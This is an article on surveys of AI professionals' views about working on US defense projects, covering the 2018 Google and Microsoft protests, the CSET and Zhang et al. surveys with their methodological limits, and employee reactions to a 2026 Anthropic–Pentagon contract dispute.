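# Surveys of AI professionals' views on defense work

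## Why researchers began to survey AI workers about military work

Surveys of AI professionals' views on defense work measure what the people who build artificial intelligence think about building it for the armed forces. The customer is mostly the US Department of Defense (DOD), or the Pentagon, which the government has also called the Department of War since 2025. The DOD used to be the main funder and buyer of technology with military uses. In *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) point out that it is neither in AI, because private companies lead the field and have more money to spend on it. The department therefore needs engineers who mostly did not set out to work in defense, and in 2018 some of them objected to doing military work.

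### The protests of 2018

The DOD set up Project Maven in April 2017 to develop software that detects and classifies objects in video, including drone footage. Google won an 18-month contract to work on it. The news site Gizmodo revealed Google's role in March 2018 (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*), and employees soon circulated a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. By early April it had more than 3,100 signatures, including dozens from senior engineers (Shane and Wakabayashi, *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*). "Google should not be in the business of war," the signers wrote. They demanded that Google cancel its part in Maven, and that it adopt and enforce a public policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (The Washington Times, 2018). By May nearly 4,000 people had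 signed and several had resigned. These were the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision, according to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018).

Google defended the contract at first. About two weeks after the resignations, however, it announced that it would not seek another Maven contract when the current one ran out in 2019, according to Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military*. In June, Google published AI principles in which it pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons or for other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. But in the same document, it promised to keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

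Google removed the pledge from its principles on February 4, 2025, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). The company explained the change in *Responsible AI*, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security.

Microsoft's employees had less effect. The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) was a contract to supply the Pentagon with cloud computing, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. On October 12, 2018, a few hours after bids were due, a post on Medium under the name "Employees of Microsoft" urged the company not to bid. FedScoop's *‘Don’t bid on JEDI,’ employees tell Microsoft* (2018) noted that outsiders could not tell how many people were behind the post or whether they worked at Microsoft. Microsoft had already bid,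 and two weeks later its president, Brad Smith, replied on the company's blog that it would stay in military work and that employees who objected could look for other projects inside the company. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019.

### The argument over a rift

A letter at one company and an anonymous post at another soon led to the claim that people with AI skills throughout the industry were unwilling to work with the Pentagon. Amy Zegart and Kevin Childs made this case in Defense One's *The Divide Between Silicon Valley and Washington Is a National-Security Threat* (2018). They called the rift "real, deep, and a long time coming" and gave three causes: few people in technology know anyone in uniform, engineers and policymakers have had different educations, and the people in power are older in Washington than in Silicon Valley. Their evidence about engineers was a focus group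 of Stanford computer science students and one executive's remark that none of the company's engineers had ever seen anyone from the military. They also quoted General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who found it "inexplicable" that the private sector would not cooperate. But Zegart and Childs also guessed that Google engineers who object to improving targeting algorithms might be eager to help defend American satellites. If they are right, the rift is much smaller, because the engineers object to a particular use of their work rather than to working with the military.

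Others thought the conflict was exaggerated. Captain Sean Heritage of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, called the supposed showdown "really a non-story" in FedScoop's *DIU says the relationship between DOD and Silicon Valley is just fine*. He said companies had hated to admit any tie to the military after Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance, but by 2018 more of them were coming forward with each call for proposals. His account is some evidence against a rift, but his office existed to win companies over, and it dealt with companies that had chosen to come. The strategist Peter Singer also called the talk of a rift "overblown" in Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense*. The article's counterexample was that Microsoft and Amazon kept bidding for JEDI after their employees complained.

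Olney (2019) took a third position in *The Rift Between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon Is Economic, Not Moral*, accepting that a gap existed but attributing it to money. On this view, a firm may avoid defense work because government contracts are slow and small compared with its other business, whatever its engineers believe.

Google's own conduct fits more than one of these accounts. Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* reports that Google said it declined to bid for JEDI because it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles and because it lacked the required security clearances. In the Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*, a 2020 request for permission to run a survey, officials wrote that Google's engineers had forced the company out of both Maven and JEDI, and did not mention the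 clearances. They also acknowledged how little anyone knew, and complained that commentators had relied on their own preconceptions or on anecdotes about individual engineers.

### The evidence before the main surveys

Some figures did exist, and each side could cite one that supported its view. The most negative comes from *The Rocky Relationship Between Washington and Silicon Valley*, a 2017 study by two think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Copia Institute. Nearly 80 percent of respondents rated collaboration between the technology and security policy communities as "poor" or "very poor." The researchers had chosen a small group of executives, policy experts, academics and consultants for their experience, and described the sample as nonscientific. They finished the survey before the November 2016 election, months before Maven began. Respondents complained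 about meetings that led nowhere, lawyers, and the slow pace of government. All of them thought the policy community would gain from closer cooperation, and all but two thought technology companies would. The low ratings don't show that respondents were unwilling to work together, and the study contains almost nothing about rank-and-file engineers.

By contrast, 59 percent of technology workers in a BuzzFeed News poll agreed that "tech companies should work with the US government on military projects." The poll questioned 1,000 technology professionals between December 27, 2018 and January 10, 2019, and based its results on those with full-time jobs at technology companies with 500 or more employees. In a separate poll of 1,000 American consumers, the figure was 38 percent, so technology workers appeared more supportive of military work than the public.

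That result is striking so soon after the Maven protests, which took place half a year earlier, but it is hard to know how reliable it is. The poll was mainly about the news media and included only one statement on the military, in which "military projects" could mean payroll software or missile guidance. Respondents had to agree or disagree with statements, and people tend to agree with statements put to them. The poll shows signs of this, since 52 percent agreed that employees should speak freely with the media and 49 percent agreed that employees should not share information with it. BuzzFeed News gave a margin of error of three percentage points, but only as the figure for a probability sample of that size, in which the people invited are chosen by chance. Aiken and colleagues noted how little was disclosed about the poll's sampling and methods. They added that most respondents worked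 in IT services and technology roles, a much wider group than people who build AI.

Jack Poulson's *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2020) examined four and a half years of public federal contracting records rather than opinions. Poulson had been a senior research scientist at Google and resigned in 2018 over its search engine work for China, according to Marketplace's *Contracts between Big Tech and the military can fly under the radar* (2020). He avoided dollar totals because the records are messy. The JEDI award, for instance, appears with a minimum value of zero and a maximum of $10 billion. Instead, he ranked companies within each agency by three measures of contract value and kept each company's best rank. He found a range of attitudes to government work and no systemic divide. Among the best-known technology companies, only Facebook, Apple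 and Twitter seemed to be staying out of major military and law enforcement contracts.

Acquisition Talk's *Is there really a Silicon Valley/Military divide?* (2020) grants that this conclusion may well be true but says it answers the wrong question. It argues that how much Pentagon contracts matter to a company is more important than whether it has them. Microsoft's Pentagon contracts in 2019 came to less than half a percent of its revenue. A more basic problem is that contracts reflect managers' decisions and may not reflect employees' views. Microsoft's managers bid for JEDI regardless of what their employees wrote. Some employees may not even know that they have done military work, since defense contractors can adapt commercial software to purposes its programmers never intended, as Breaking Defense's *Silicon Valley Giants — Not Start-Ups — Dominate DoD Tech $$* (2020) describes.

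### Why a count of signatures is not a survey

The Google letter came directly from workers, and many signed it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 70,000 employees at the time, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Thousands of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop providing AI*, so the signers made up between 4 and 6 percent of them. That share does not show that the other employees had no objection, although a writer in War on the Rocks treated the objectors as a small band of "techno-moralists." Someone who did not sign may have approved of Maven, had no opinion, disliked the contract but feared for a promotion, or never seen the letter. Others may have wanted Google out of Maven but found a permanent ban on warfare technology too sweeping, and they could not endorse one demand without the other. Nobody circulated a rival letter in support of Maven, so the number of supporters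 is unknown.

A survey avoids this by asking people who have not come forward and offering them all the same choice of answers. It also has its own problems, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a company has 10,000 engineers, exactly half of them oppose Pentagon work, and a researcher wants to find this out. She uses the staff directory as her sampling frame, the list from which she chooses people to invite. Any contractor missing from the directory cannot be invited. She invites 1,000 engineers at random and 200 answer, so her response rate, the share of those invited who answered, is 20 percent.

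Nonresponse bias occurs when the people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who don't. Suppose a researcher surveys 1,000 AI workers, half of whom oppose military work. If opponents care more about the subject, 30 percent of them might answer, compared with 10 percent of the others. Opponents would then give 150 of the 200 answers, and the researcher would report 75 percent opposition when the true figure is 50 percent. The survey could also understate opposition, if people who dislike the Pentagon delete any email that mentions it.

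The usual statistics don't account for bias from who chooses to reply. A confidence interval is the range of true values compatible with a sample's result, given chance alone, and a margin of error is half the width of that range. For 75 percent of 200 answers, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 69 to 81 percent. The true figure lies far outside that range because the interval accounts only for chance in sampling.

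A researcher can draw firmer conclusions from a survey experiment, in which she randomly gives people different versions of a question. For example, half of the engineers might read about software that maps flood damage and the other half about software that picks targets. Because chance decided who read which version, she can attribute a clear difference between their answers to the wording. Even with a low response rate, the comparison is valid for the people who answered, although they may not resemble the rest of the company.

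Every survey of this kind measures what people say they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. An engineer who ticks "I would refuse" may still do the work when a manager assigns it.

### Would you, should they, are you comfortable

It also matters whether the researcher asks people if they would do a piece of military work themselves, if other people or companies should do it, or if they are comfortable with the military using the result. The same person may answer these questions differently. A pacifist may refuse to write targeting software and still accept that a democracy's army should be able to buy it from someone. Another engineer may take the job for the interesting problems but be uneasy about who will use the software.

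In July 2019 the workplace chat app Blind asked its users two questions, this time about law enforcement, and got 3,826 answers. Slightly more than half of those at Microsoft, Google and Amazon were willing to create AI for law enforcement, while roughly seven in ten worried about the misuse of AI, according to FedScoop's *Many workers at AI companies have reservations about law enforcement use*. The respondents were users of one app who chose to reply, so the percentages are weak evidence about the companies' workforces, but they do show that many respondents held both views. The BuzzFeed News statement, by contrast, was only about what companies should do, so agreeing with it did not mean that a respondent was willing to do the work.

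The three main surveys asked different questions about military work. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked machine learning researchers mainly whether other researchers should build military applications of AI. Between March and May 2020, Aiken and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked AI professionals at US companies how they would feel about working on a project funded by the US Department of Defense (DOD). In 2020 and 2021, the RAND Corporation, a research institute under contract to the DOD, asked software engineers how comfortable they were with different military uses of AI.

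## Willingness to work on Pentagon projects in the CSET survey

Of the three main surveys, the one by Aiken and colleagues comes closest to asking AI workers whether they would take on Pentagon work themselves. It defined AI professionals as people at US AI companies who listed at least one of seven skills on LinkedIn, such as machine learning or computer vision. The researchers selected the six metropolitan areas with the most AI professionals: San Francisco, Seattle, Los Angeles, New York, Washington and Boston. In each area, they chose the companies with the highest concentration of AI skills in three size brackets, then sampled employees at random. Although the definition required only one listed skill, 81 percent of respondents to the pilot versions said their job involved AI research or development.

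The researchers emailed about 4,000 people and got 160 responses, a response rate of 4 percent, or 3 percent without the people who stopped partway. To get more answers, the researchers cut the main version to five core questions and made the other 20 optional. Many respondents skipped the optional part or gave up during it. The main question got 140 answers, but most of the questions about reasons and background got only 60 to 80. The people who answered those may have cared more about the subject than the other respondents.

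The report's title quotes answers to two open questions, which asked for the most convincing reasons to work on a DOD contract and not to. One reason given for doing so was "cool projects," and one given against was "expanding the efficiency of the murderous American war machine." Aiken and colleagues chose the quotations to illustrate two poles of opinion and warned that they don't represent the main findings.

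A later CSET page, which compares the survey with RAND's, reports 164 responses and a 1.4 percent response rate. Those figures imply nearly 12,000 invitations instead of 4,000. The page also dates the survey to 2019, though the researchers had held only two focus groups by then. It refers readers to the 2020 report for the sampling method but does not explain the discrepancy. The 2020 report is the better source because it documents each round of invitations.

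### Positive, neutral and negative answers

The main question was whether respondents generally felt negative, neutral or positive about working on an AI project with DOD funding. Of the 140 who answered, 38 percent were positive, 39 percent neutral and 24 percent negative, according to FedScoop. The percentages total 101 because of rounding. The 95 percent confidence interval for the negative share runs from about 18 to 32 percent.

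Aiken and colleagues reported that most AI professionals were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon projects. Most were also neutral or negative, so how to read the result depends on what the neutral respondents meant. Some may have had no opinion, and others may have wanted to know what the project was before they answered. The experiment later in the survey suggests that the second group was large, because 64 percent said they were willing to work on the specific contract they read about.

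Few respondents felt strongly about working on Pentagon projects. Some pilot respondents had only three answers to choose from, but of the 90 people who answered on a five-point scale, 7 percent, or about six people, were "extremely negative," according to a CSET commentary on the survey. Somewhat more were extremely positive. Aiken told FedScoop that a "pretty significant chunk" of the industry felt strongly about not working with the DOD, but "not enough to merit the narrative" of a rift.

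The survey also provides little evidence that hostility to Pentagon work is concentrated in Silicon Valley. Aiken and colleagues found no significant difference between the East and West Coasts, or between companies with more and fewer than 10,000 employees. However, the sample was so small that the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Reasons for and against

When respondents gave a reason for DOD work in their own words, about 65 percent wrote about doing good, most often for their country. Forty percent mentioned research and funding, including access to data and equipment unavailable elsewhere. When they picked from a list instead, they chose interesting problems most often and access to unique resources second, while just under half chose civic duty or the chance to influence the DOD.

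The researchers offered two explanations. The list left out some ways of doing good, such as advancing science, or people may think first of doing good but find interesting problems more compelling once reminded of them. News coverage followed the list's ranking. Aiken told Axios that the biggest draw was "doing cutting-edge research on complex problems," and FedScoop played down patriotism as a motive. The open answers don't support that ranking, and they have the advantage of being unprompted.

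The most common reason against working on Pentagon projects was harm, which 59 percent of respondents named in their own words. Some meant killing in general, and others meant autonomous weapons, mass surveillance or weak safety procedures. The researchers asked everyone for the best reason on each side, including people who wanted to do the work, so respondents who named harm didn't necessarily oppose it. Seven people wrote that there was no convincing reason against the work. The second most common reason was limits on research, such as publishing restrictions and bureaucracy.

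Discomfort with how the DOD might use the work ranked first among the downsides. The 17 people with negative views overwhelmingly chose it, and only one of them chose security clearances. The 34 with positive views were more likely to cite clearances and poorly resourced projects. Faster clearances might therefore appeal mainly to people who already like the work.

Aiken and colleagues then asked 133 people what would make them more willing to work on Pentagon projects. The most popular answer, among people with positive and negative views alike, was providing a global benefit such as humanitarian relief. A majority also chose funding for basic research only, and just over 40 percent chose defensive applications or stronger commitments on safety or privacy. Forty percent of people with positive views said a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing, compared with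 9 percent (three of 33) of those with negative views. People with negative views were more interested in administrative or non-combat work, which 45 percent of them chose.

The Pentagon had tried to offer reassurance by adopting five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had directed its Joint AI Center, said that Maven might have turned out differently if the principles had existed three years earlier. The survey went out within weeks of their adoption, and 67 percent of respondents were not at all familiar with them. The researchers supplied a link and asked whether the principles changed respondents' willingness to work on Pentagon projects. More than half of the 72 who answered said no, and nearly all the rest said they were now more willing. This modest effect may be an overestimate, since respondents had just been pointed to the principles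 and could guess what answer would seem reasonable.

### Experience, familiarity and trust

Just over half of respondents had worked for an organization with DOD-funded projects, and 27 percent had worked on such a project directly, according to the CSET commentary. People with this experience were more positive, especially those who had done the work themselves. People who knew more about the DOD's AI projects and people with high trust in the US government were also more positive.

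Aiken told FedScoop that the link between knowledge and willingness was not causal. Still, the CSET commentary leans toward the view that contact with the Pentagon makes people more willing to work with it. It recommends that the DOD explain its priorities better, and treats respondents' fears of "autonomous killer drones" as partly a misconception, on the grounds that most US military investment in autonomy supports human soldiers and does not replace them. Abhishek Gupta, who summarized the report by Aiken and colleagues for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, suggested that experience might change people's views either because they discover that the work is worthwhile or because they get used to it and stop noticing the ethical problems.

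A simpler possibility is that people who dislike the military avoid military work. The survey has some evidence for this, since some respondents said concerns about the DOD had affected where they worked or which projects they took. The researchers also checked federal contracting records and found that views did not depend on whether a person's current employer had held a DOD contract since 2015. They thought this was because many employees don't know about such contracts. Only 17 percent of respondents said they always knew who funded their projects.

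### The experiment

The strongest evidence in the survey comes from an experiment with 118 people. Each read one of five randomly assigned descriptions of a DOD contract that their employer was considering. Two contracts were for predicting extreme weather to help with disaster relief, either in the United States or around the world with US allies. Two others were for augmented-reality headsets, which overlay computer images on what the wearer sees, to make soldiers more effective on the battlefield. One supported US combat efforts and the other was part of an initiative with allies. The fifth was for improving the DOD's back-office operations.

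Willingness was highest for US disaster relief, at 86 percent, compared with 81 percent for global disaster relief and 42 percent for the US battlefield. Across all five contracts, 64 percent were willing, including 41 percent who were very willing.

These percentages describe very small groups. Only 19 people read about the US battlefield contract, so 42 percent means eight people, and one more yes would have raised the figure by five points. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 23 to 64 percent, using Wilson's method, which is standard for small samples. The 86 percent for US disaster relief means 18 people out of 21, with an interval of about 65 to 95 percent. The gap between the two is unlikely to be chance, but its size is very uncertain, with an interval of about 14 to 65 percentage points by the same method. Aiken and colleagues had stronger evidence when they combined the US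 and global versions, and found that average willingness was clearly higher for disaster relief than for the battlefield.

The CSET researchers found that whether a project's scope was US or global had no significant effect on willingness to work on it. This is weak evidence that scope doesn't matter, because with 40 people in the US groups and 53 in the global ones, the survey would probably have missed a real difference of ten points. The result also seems odd given the popularity of "global benefit" in the earlier question. The researchers think respondents to that question were attracted by its example, humanitarian relief, rather than by the global scope.

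Back-office work was also less popular than disaster relief. This is harder to explain, because people who objected only to violence should have been willing to help with administration. Respondents may have found the work dull, or some may have disliked helping the DOD with anything that had no humanitarian purpose. The survey results don't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers also asked respondents what they would do if their employer bid for the contract, using a list of actions adapted from Zhang and colleagues' survey. Across all five contracts, 36 percent would express interest in joining the project, 24 percent would do nothing and 20 percent would avoid working on it. Avoiding the project was the most common choice for the battlefield contracts. Very few respondents considered resigning or publicly protesting or speaking out against the bid. If employees behave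 this way, open letters show only a small part of the reluctance inside a company, and managers may never hear from those who quietly choose other work.

### What nonresponse could do

Because 96 percent of the people invited did not respond, nonresponse bias may be a bigger problem than sampling error. Of every 100 respondents, 24 were negative about DOD work. If opponents were half as likely to respond as everyone else, those 24 would count as 48 alongside the other 76, and the true share of opponents would be about 39 percent. If opponents were twice as likely to respond, the 24 would count as 12, and the true share would be about 14 percent.

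In general, if *m* is the measured share of opponents and they are *k* times as likely to answer as others, the true share is *m* / (*m* + *k*(1 − *m*)). With a response rate of 4 percent, even a small difference in how often the two groups answer would distort the result. In the 39 percent case, about 2.5 percent of opponents and 5 percent of everyone else answer. For opponents to be a majority, they would have to be less than a third as likely to answer as others, which is possible but a much stronger assumption.

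Aiken and colleagues took seriously the possibility that their respondents were not typical, and they called their results a first step. They noted that respondents matched the people invited fairly well on city and company size. San Francisco, for example, had 32 percent of respondents and 39 percent of the target population. But the survey found no clear link between views of the DOD and company size or which coast respondents lived on, so this match is weak evidence that their views were typical. Political trust would be a better test because it was associated with positive views of the DOD. Thirty-one percent of respondents trusted the US government to do what is right most or all of the time, compared with 17 percent of Americans in a 2019 Pew survey. No figures are available to show whether the respondents were unusually trusting for AI professionals or AI professionals are more trusting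 than the public.

The researchers' second reply was that the topic did not seem to put people off. When they tried an invitation without the words "defense" and "security," the response rate stayed between 3 and 4 percent. The few people who gave a reason for declining mostly said they had received the survey by mistake, had no opinion or had no time. This is somewhat reassuring, but each pilot round went to only 300 people, so it can have drawn about a dozen answers at most. The new wording could also have attracted more opponents and fewer supporters without changing the overall rate. Of the people contacted, 7 percent opted out of the survey, which is more than answered it.

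This problem affects the experiment much less. The respondents preferred contracts for disaster relief to contracts for battlefield use, whether or not they were representative of all AI professionals. The share of all AI professionals who would accept either kind of contract is much less certain.

### Whether a headset counts as a weapon

A commenter under Aguirre's *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* (2020), an essay about the dangers of autonomous weapons, objected that the survey avoided the issue that worries AI researchers most. The objection is correct that the survey left something out. Its battlefield contracts were for headsets, and it had no question about working on a weapon that selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. Such weapons came up only in a question about whether respondents knew of the international debate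 over them, and in some respondents' written comments about harm. The 42 percent figure therefore doesn't estimate willingness to build them. Willingness would probably be lower, given how often respondents named harm, but the survey doesn't show how much lower.

The headset was a contentious example, though. Microsoft had won a $480 million contract in November 2018 to supply the Army with headsets based on its HoloLens, and the following February more than 50 employees signed a letter against it that said "We did not sign up to develop weapons," as O'Brien reported in *Microsoft workers protest use of HoloLens headsets for war* (2019). A few days later, Opinio Juris' *Microsoft’s Moral Abdication* (2019) put the number of signers at nearly 100 and quoted the letter on the contract's stated aim, which included "increased lethality." CSET's description mentioned only the milder "soldier effectiveness."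 Some respondents may have thought of the Microsoft dispute and others of something like a better map, and a blunter description might have lowered the 42 percent.

The Army's headset failed for other reasons. Soldiers found it hard to wear and no better than their existing equipment, and nearly 10,000 units will stay in storage (Seck, 2026, *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals*). Its successors may be harder to distinguish from weapons. Rivet, one of two companies developing them, wants soldiers to use its smart glasses to command AI agents that would control robots and drones (Terrill, 2026, *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*). An engineer who was willing to work on headsets in 2020 might not be willing to work on these glasses.

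## Machine learning researchers' opposition to autonomous weapons and the actions they said they would take

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) reported an earlier survey in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that, unlike CSET's, included a question about building weapons that choose their own targets. In September and October 2019, they emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two largest general machine learning conferences, and 524 (17 percent) completed at least part of the survey. They registered their analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterward. The Minerva Research Initiative, the Pentagon's social science program, provided part of their funding.

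These respondents were a different group from CSET's. Just over half worked in North America and a third in Europe. Eighty percent worked in academia and 35 percent in industry, with some in both, and a third were doctoral students. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed industry engineers who build products and seldom publish. Those are the engineers a company would likely assign to a Pentagon contract.

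To check for nonresponse bias, the researchers looked up public information on 446 people who had not answered. Academics and doctoral students were more likely to respond, and highly cited researchers less likely. This check can't detect differences in opinion about the military. But much of the survey was about other subjects, such as forecasts of AI progress and the countries where researchers wanted to work, so people's views of the military probably had less influence on whether they answered than in CSET's survey.

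### Views on three applications

Each respondent judged two of three applications, chosen at random: lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance technology for intelligence agencies, and software to improve military logistics. The researchers defined lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can pick targets and fire by themselves after a person has switched them on. Respondents rated their support for other researchers in their country working on each application for that country's military or intelligence agencies, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

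| Application | People asked | Average | Opposed | Neutral | In favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 306 | −1.3 | 74% | 14% | 7% |
| Surveillance | 289 | −0.3 | 41% | 26% | 28% |
| Logistics | 281 | 0.5 | 14% | 36% | 44% |

The remaining respondents answered "I don't know" or left the question blank. Strong opposition varied even more by application, from 58 percent for autonomous weapons to 20 percent for surveillance and 6 percent for logistics. Only two of the 306 people asked about autonomous weapons strongly supported the work.

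The 95 percent confidence interval for opposition to autonomous weapons runs from about 69 to 78 percent. Nonresponse could still have distorted the figure, but by the formula applied earlier to CSET's results, opponents would have to be 2.8 times as likely to answer as everyone else for the true share to be only half.

The logistics result suggests that few of these researchers reject all military work. Respondents were told that the software could help the military store, buy and transport weapons as well as food, yet only 40 of 281 opposed it. This fits CSET's finding that AI professionals preferred humanitarian projects to battlefield ones.

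Respondents may have pictured different things when they read about autonomous weapons. The definition arguably covers the automatic guns that have defended warships against missiles for decades, but some respondents may have imagined a drone hunting people. The researchers also didn't ask why respondents objected. Some may think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill, while others may think the technology is too unreliable and could change their minds if it improved.

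Researchers in industry and academia opposed autonomous weapons about equally, with average scores of −1.29 and −1.31, so the sample's academic majority does not explain the opposition. Industry researchers were more opposed to surveillance than academic researchers were, averaging −0.54 compared with −0.19.

Opposition to autonomous weapons varied more by where people had studied as undergraduates. The average was −1.46 for Europe, −1.30 for North America and −1.13 for Asia. People who had studied in China were the least opposed, at −0.89, but there were only 41 of them. The question was about the country where a respondent did research, and very few respondents did research in China, so this figure doesn't measure opinion of China's armed forces. In every group, autonomous weapons were the least popular application and logistics the most popular.

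### Maven and trust in the military

Zhang and colleagues also asked about Google's decision not to renew its contract for Project Maven. Fifty-nine percent supported the decision, 9 percent opposed it and 23 percent were neutral. People who opposed work on autonomous weapons were more likely to support the decision.

Support for Google's withdrawal was higher than opposition to surveillance research, although Maven's software analyzed video. The wording of the question may partly explain this, because respondents read that some Google employees had "voiced ethical concerns" but saw no argument for keeping the contract. They may also have supported the decision because they thought a company should listen to its staff, whatever they thought of Maven.

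The surveyed researchers trusted the US military much less than the American public did. Respondents rated how much they would trust various organizations to act in the public's interest if those organizations could strongly shape advanced AI. The scale ran from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, the military averaged 1.56, and the only other group rated as highly was university researchers.

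The comparison is imperfect because the public rated its confidence in the military to develop AI, which is a narrower question. The 0.73 is also the average of only 56 answers, since each respondent saw five organizations, but its confidence interval, about 0.5 to 0.9, is still far below the public's rating.

The researchers seem to distrust the rest of the state less than they distrust the military. Those working in the United States rated the US government 1.11, about the same as the public's 1.05. Nationality may explain some of the gap between the researchers' and the public's ratings of the military, since 54 percent of all respondents worked in North America but only about 27 percent had studied there as undergraduates. People who had studied in the United States rated the military somewhat higher, at 0.92, but only 17 of them rated it.

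Researchers also attached less importance than the public to competition with China, a common argument for military AI. On another scale from 0 to 3, they rated the importance of reducing the risks of US-Chinese competition over AI at 1.8 on average, the lowest of 13 issues, while the public rated it at 2.5. Zhang and colleagues caution that researchers may have thought the risks real but doubted that companies and governments could manage them. Researchers and the public gave similar ratings to treaties to prevent the misuse of autonomous weapons, 2.5 and 2.6 respectively, so concern about these weapons is not limited to people who work on AI.

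### What opponents said they would do

People who opposed an application got a further question: what would they do if their own organization decided to research it? They could choose several actions. Of the 225 opponents of autonomous weapons who got this question:

- 75 percent would actively avoid working on the project
- 69 percent would express concern to a superior involved in the decision
- 61 percent would sign a petition
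- 42 percent would resign or threaten to resign
- 40 percent would join a public protest
- 34 percent would speak out publicly to the media or online

Only two people would do nothing.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 31 percent of everyone asked about autonomous weapons would resign or threaten to. These are the same people as the 42 percent of opponents who said they would, because 226 of the 306 people asked (about 74 percent) opposed the work, and 42 percent of 74 percent is 31 percent. This calculation is correct only if nobody outside the group of opponents would resign, which is a reasonable assumption. The same method gives 55 percent for avoiding the project, but that figure is more likely to be too low because some neutral people might also prefer other work.

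The 31 percent includes both people who would resign and people who would only threaten to, because the survey combined the two in one answer. It doesn't show how many had each in mind, so the share who would leave is unknown. Resigning means giving up the job, while someone who threatens to resign may get a concession, or may back down and stay.

The setting was also unlike many respondents' own jobs, since most worked in academia, where a professor can usually turn down a grant without leaving the university. A doctoral student who resigned might have to give up a degree. Very few people in CSET's survey considered resigning, but none of the contracts it asked about was for an autonomous weapon.

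The answers are more informative as a measure of how strongly people felt. Similar shares of opponents said they would avoid working on each application: 75 percent for autonomous weapons, 74 percent for surveillance and 72 percent for logistics software. But the share who said they would resign or threaten to resign was 42 percent for autonomous weapons, 27 percent for surveillance and 18 percent for logistics software.

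### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, AI workers could react to an actual dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic prohibited customers from using its AI model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include the words "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on February 26. These dates come from a court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

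According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. It did not reject military work in general. In March, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic sued. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1 in September. In October, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had requested a rehearing. In November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the full court would probably agree.

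*Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported on March 10 that nearly 900 employees of Anthropic's rivals Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter urging their own leaders to refuse government requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal targeting. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, which they signed in a personal capacity.

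OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's negotiations collapsing, and appeared to accept terms that Anthropic had rejected. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned over the deal and said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got."

### Comparing the survey with the protests

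The 900 signers were less than 1 percent of the two companies' staff, since Google's parent company alone had nearly 99,000 employees at the end of 2018, according to its annual report, and has grown since. That share seems tiny compared with the survey, in which 45 percent of everyone asked about autonomous weapons said they would sign a petition.

But the two percentages are hard to compare. Most employees of Google and OpenAI don't publish at machine learning conferences, and many work in sales or administration. The survey also asked respondents to suppose that their organization had already decided to research autonomous weapons. The signers of the 2026 letter asked their employers to refuse certain requests, and OpenAI's acceptance of broad contract terms is not the same as a decision to build such a weapon. Some employees may have seen no need to sign unless their company made that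 decision.

The most common actions in the survey, avoiding the project and complaining to a manager, also leave no public record. Kalinowski resigned publicly, but others may have left without announcing it, so a count of announced resignations is only a minimum.

People who did sign the letter may have had different reasons, since it covered both surveillance and autonomous targeting. The 2019 survey found far more opposition to autonomous weapons than to surveillance research. The court brief is even weaker evidence about attitudes to weapons, because a supporter of autonomous weapons could agree with its signers' warning that punishing Anthropic would harm American competitiveness in AI.

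As in 2018, a missing signature is not clear evidence that an employee disagreed. Employees in 2026 also had reason to worry about opposing a government that had just punished a competitor. The clearest case is Anthropic, which had already refused the Pentagon's terms, so employees who agreed with the refusal had no reason to petition for it.

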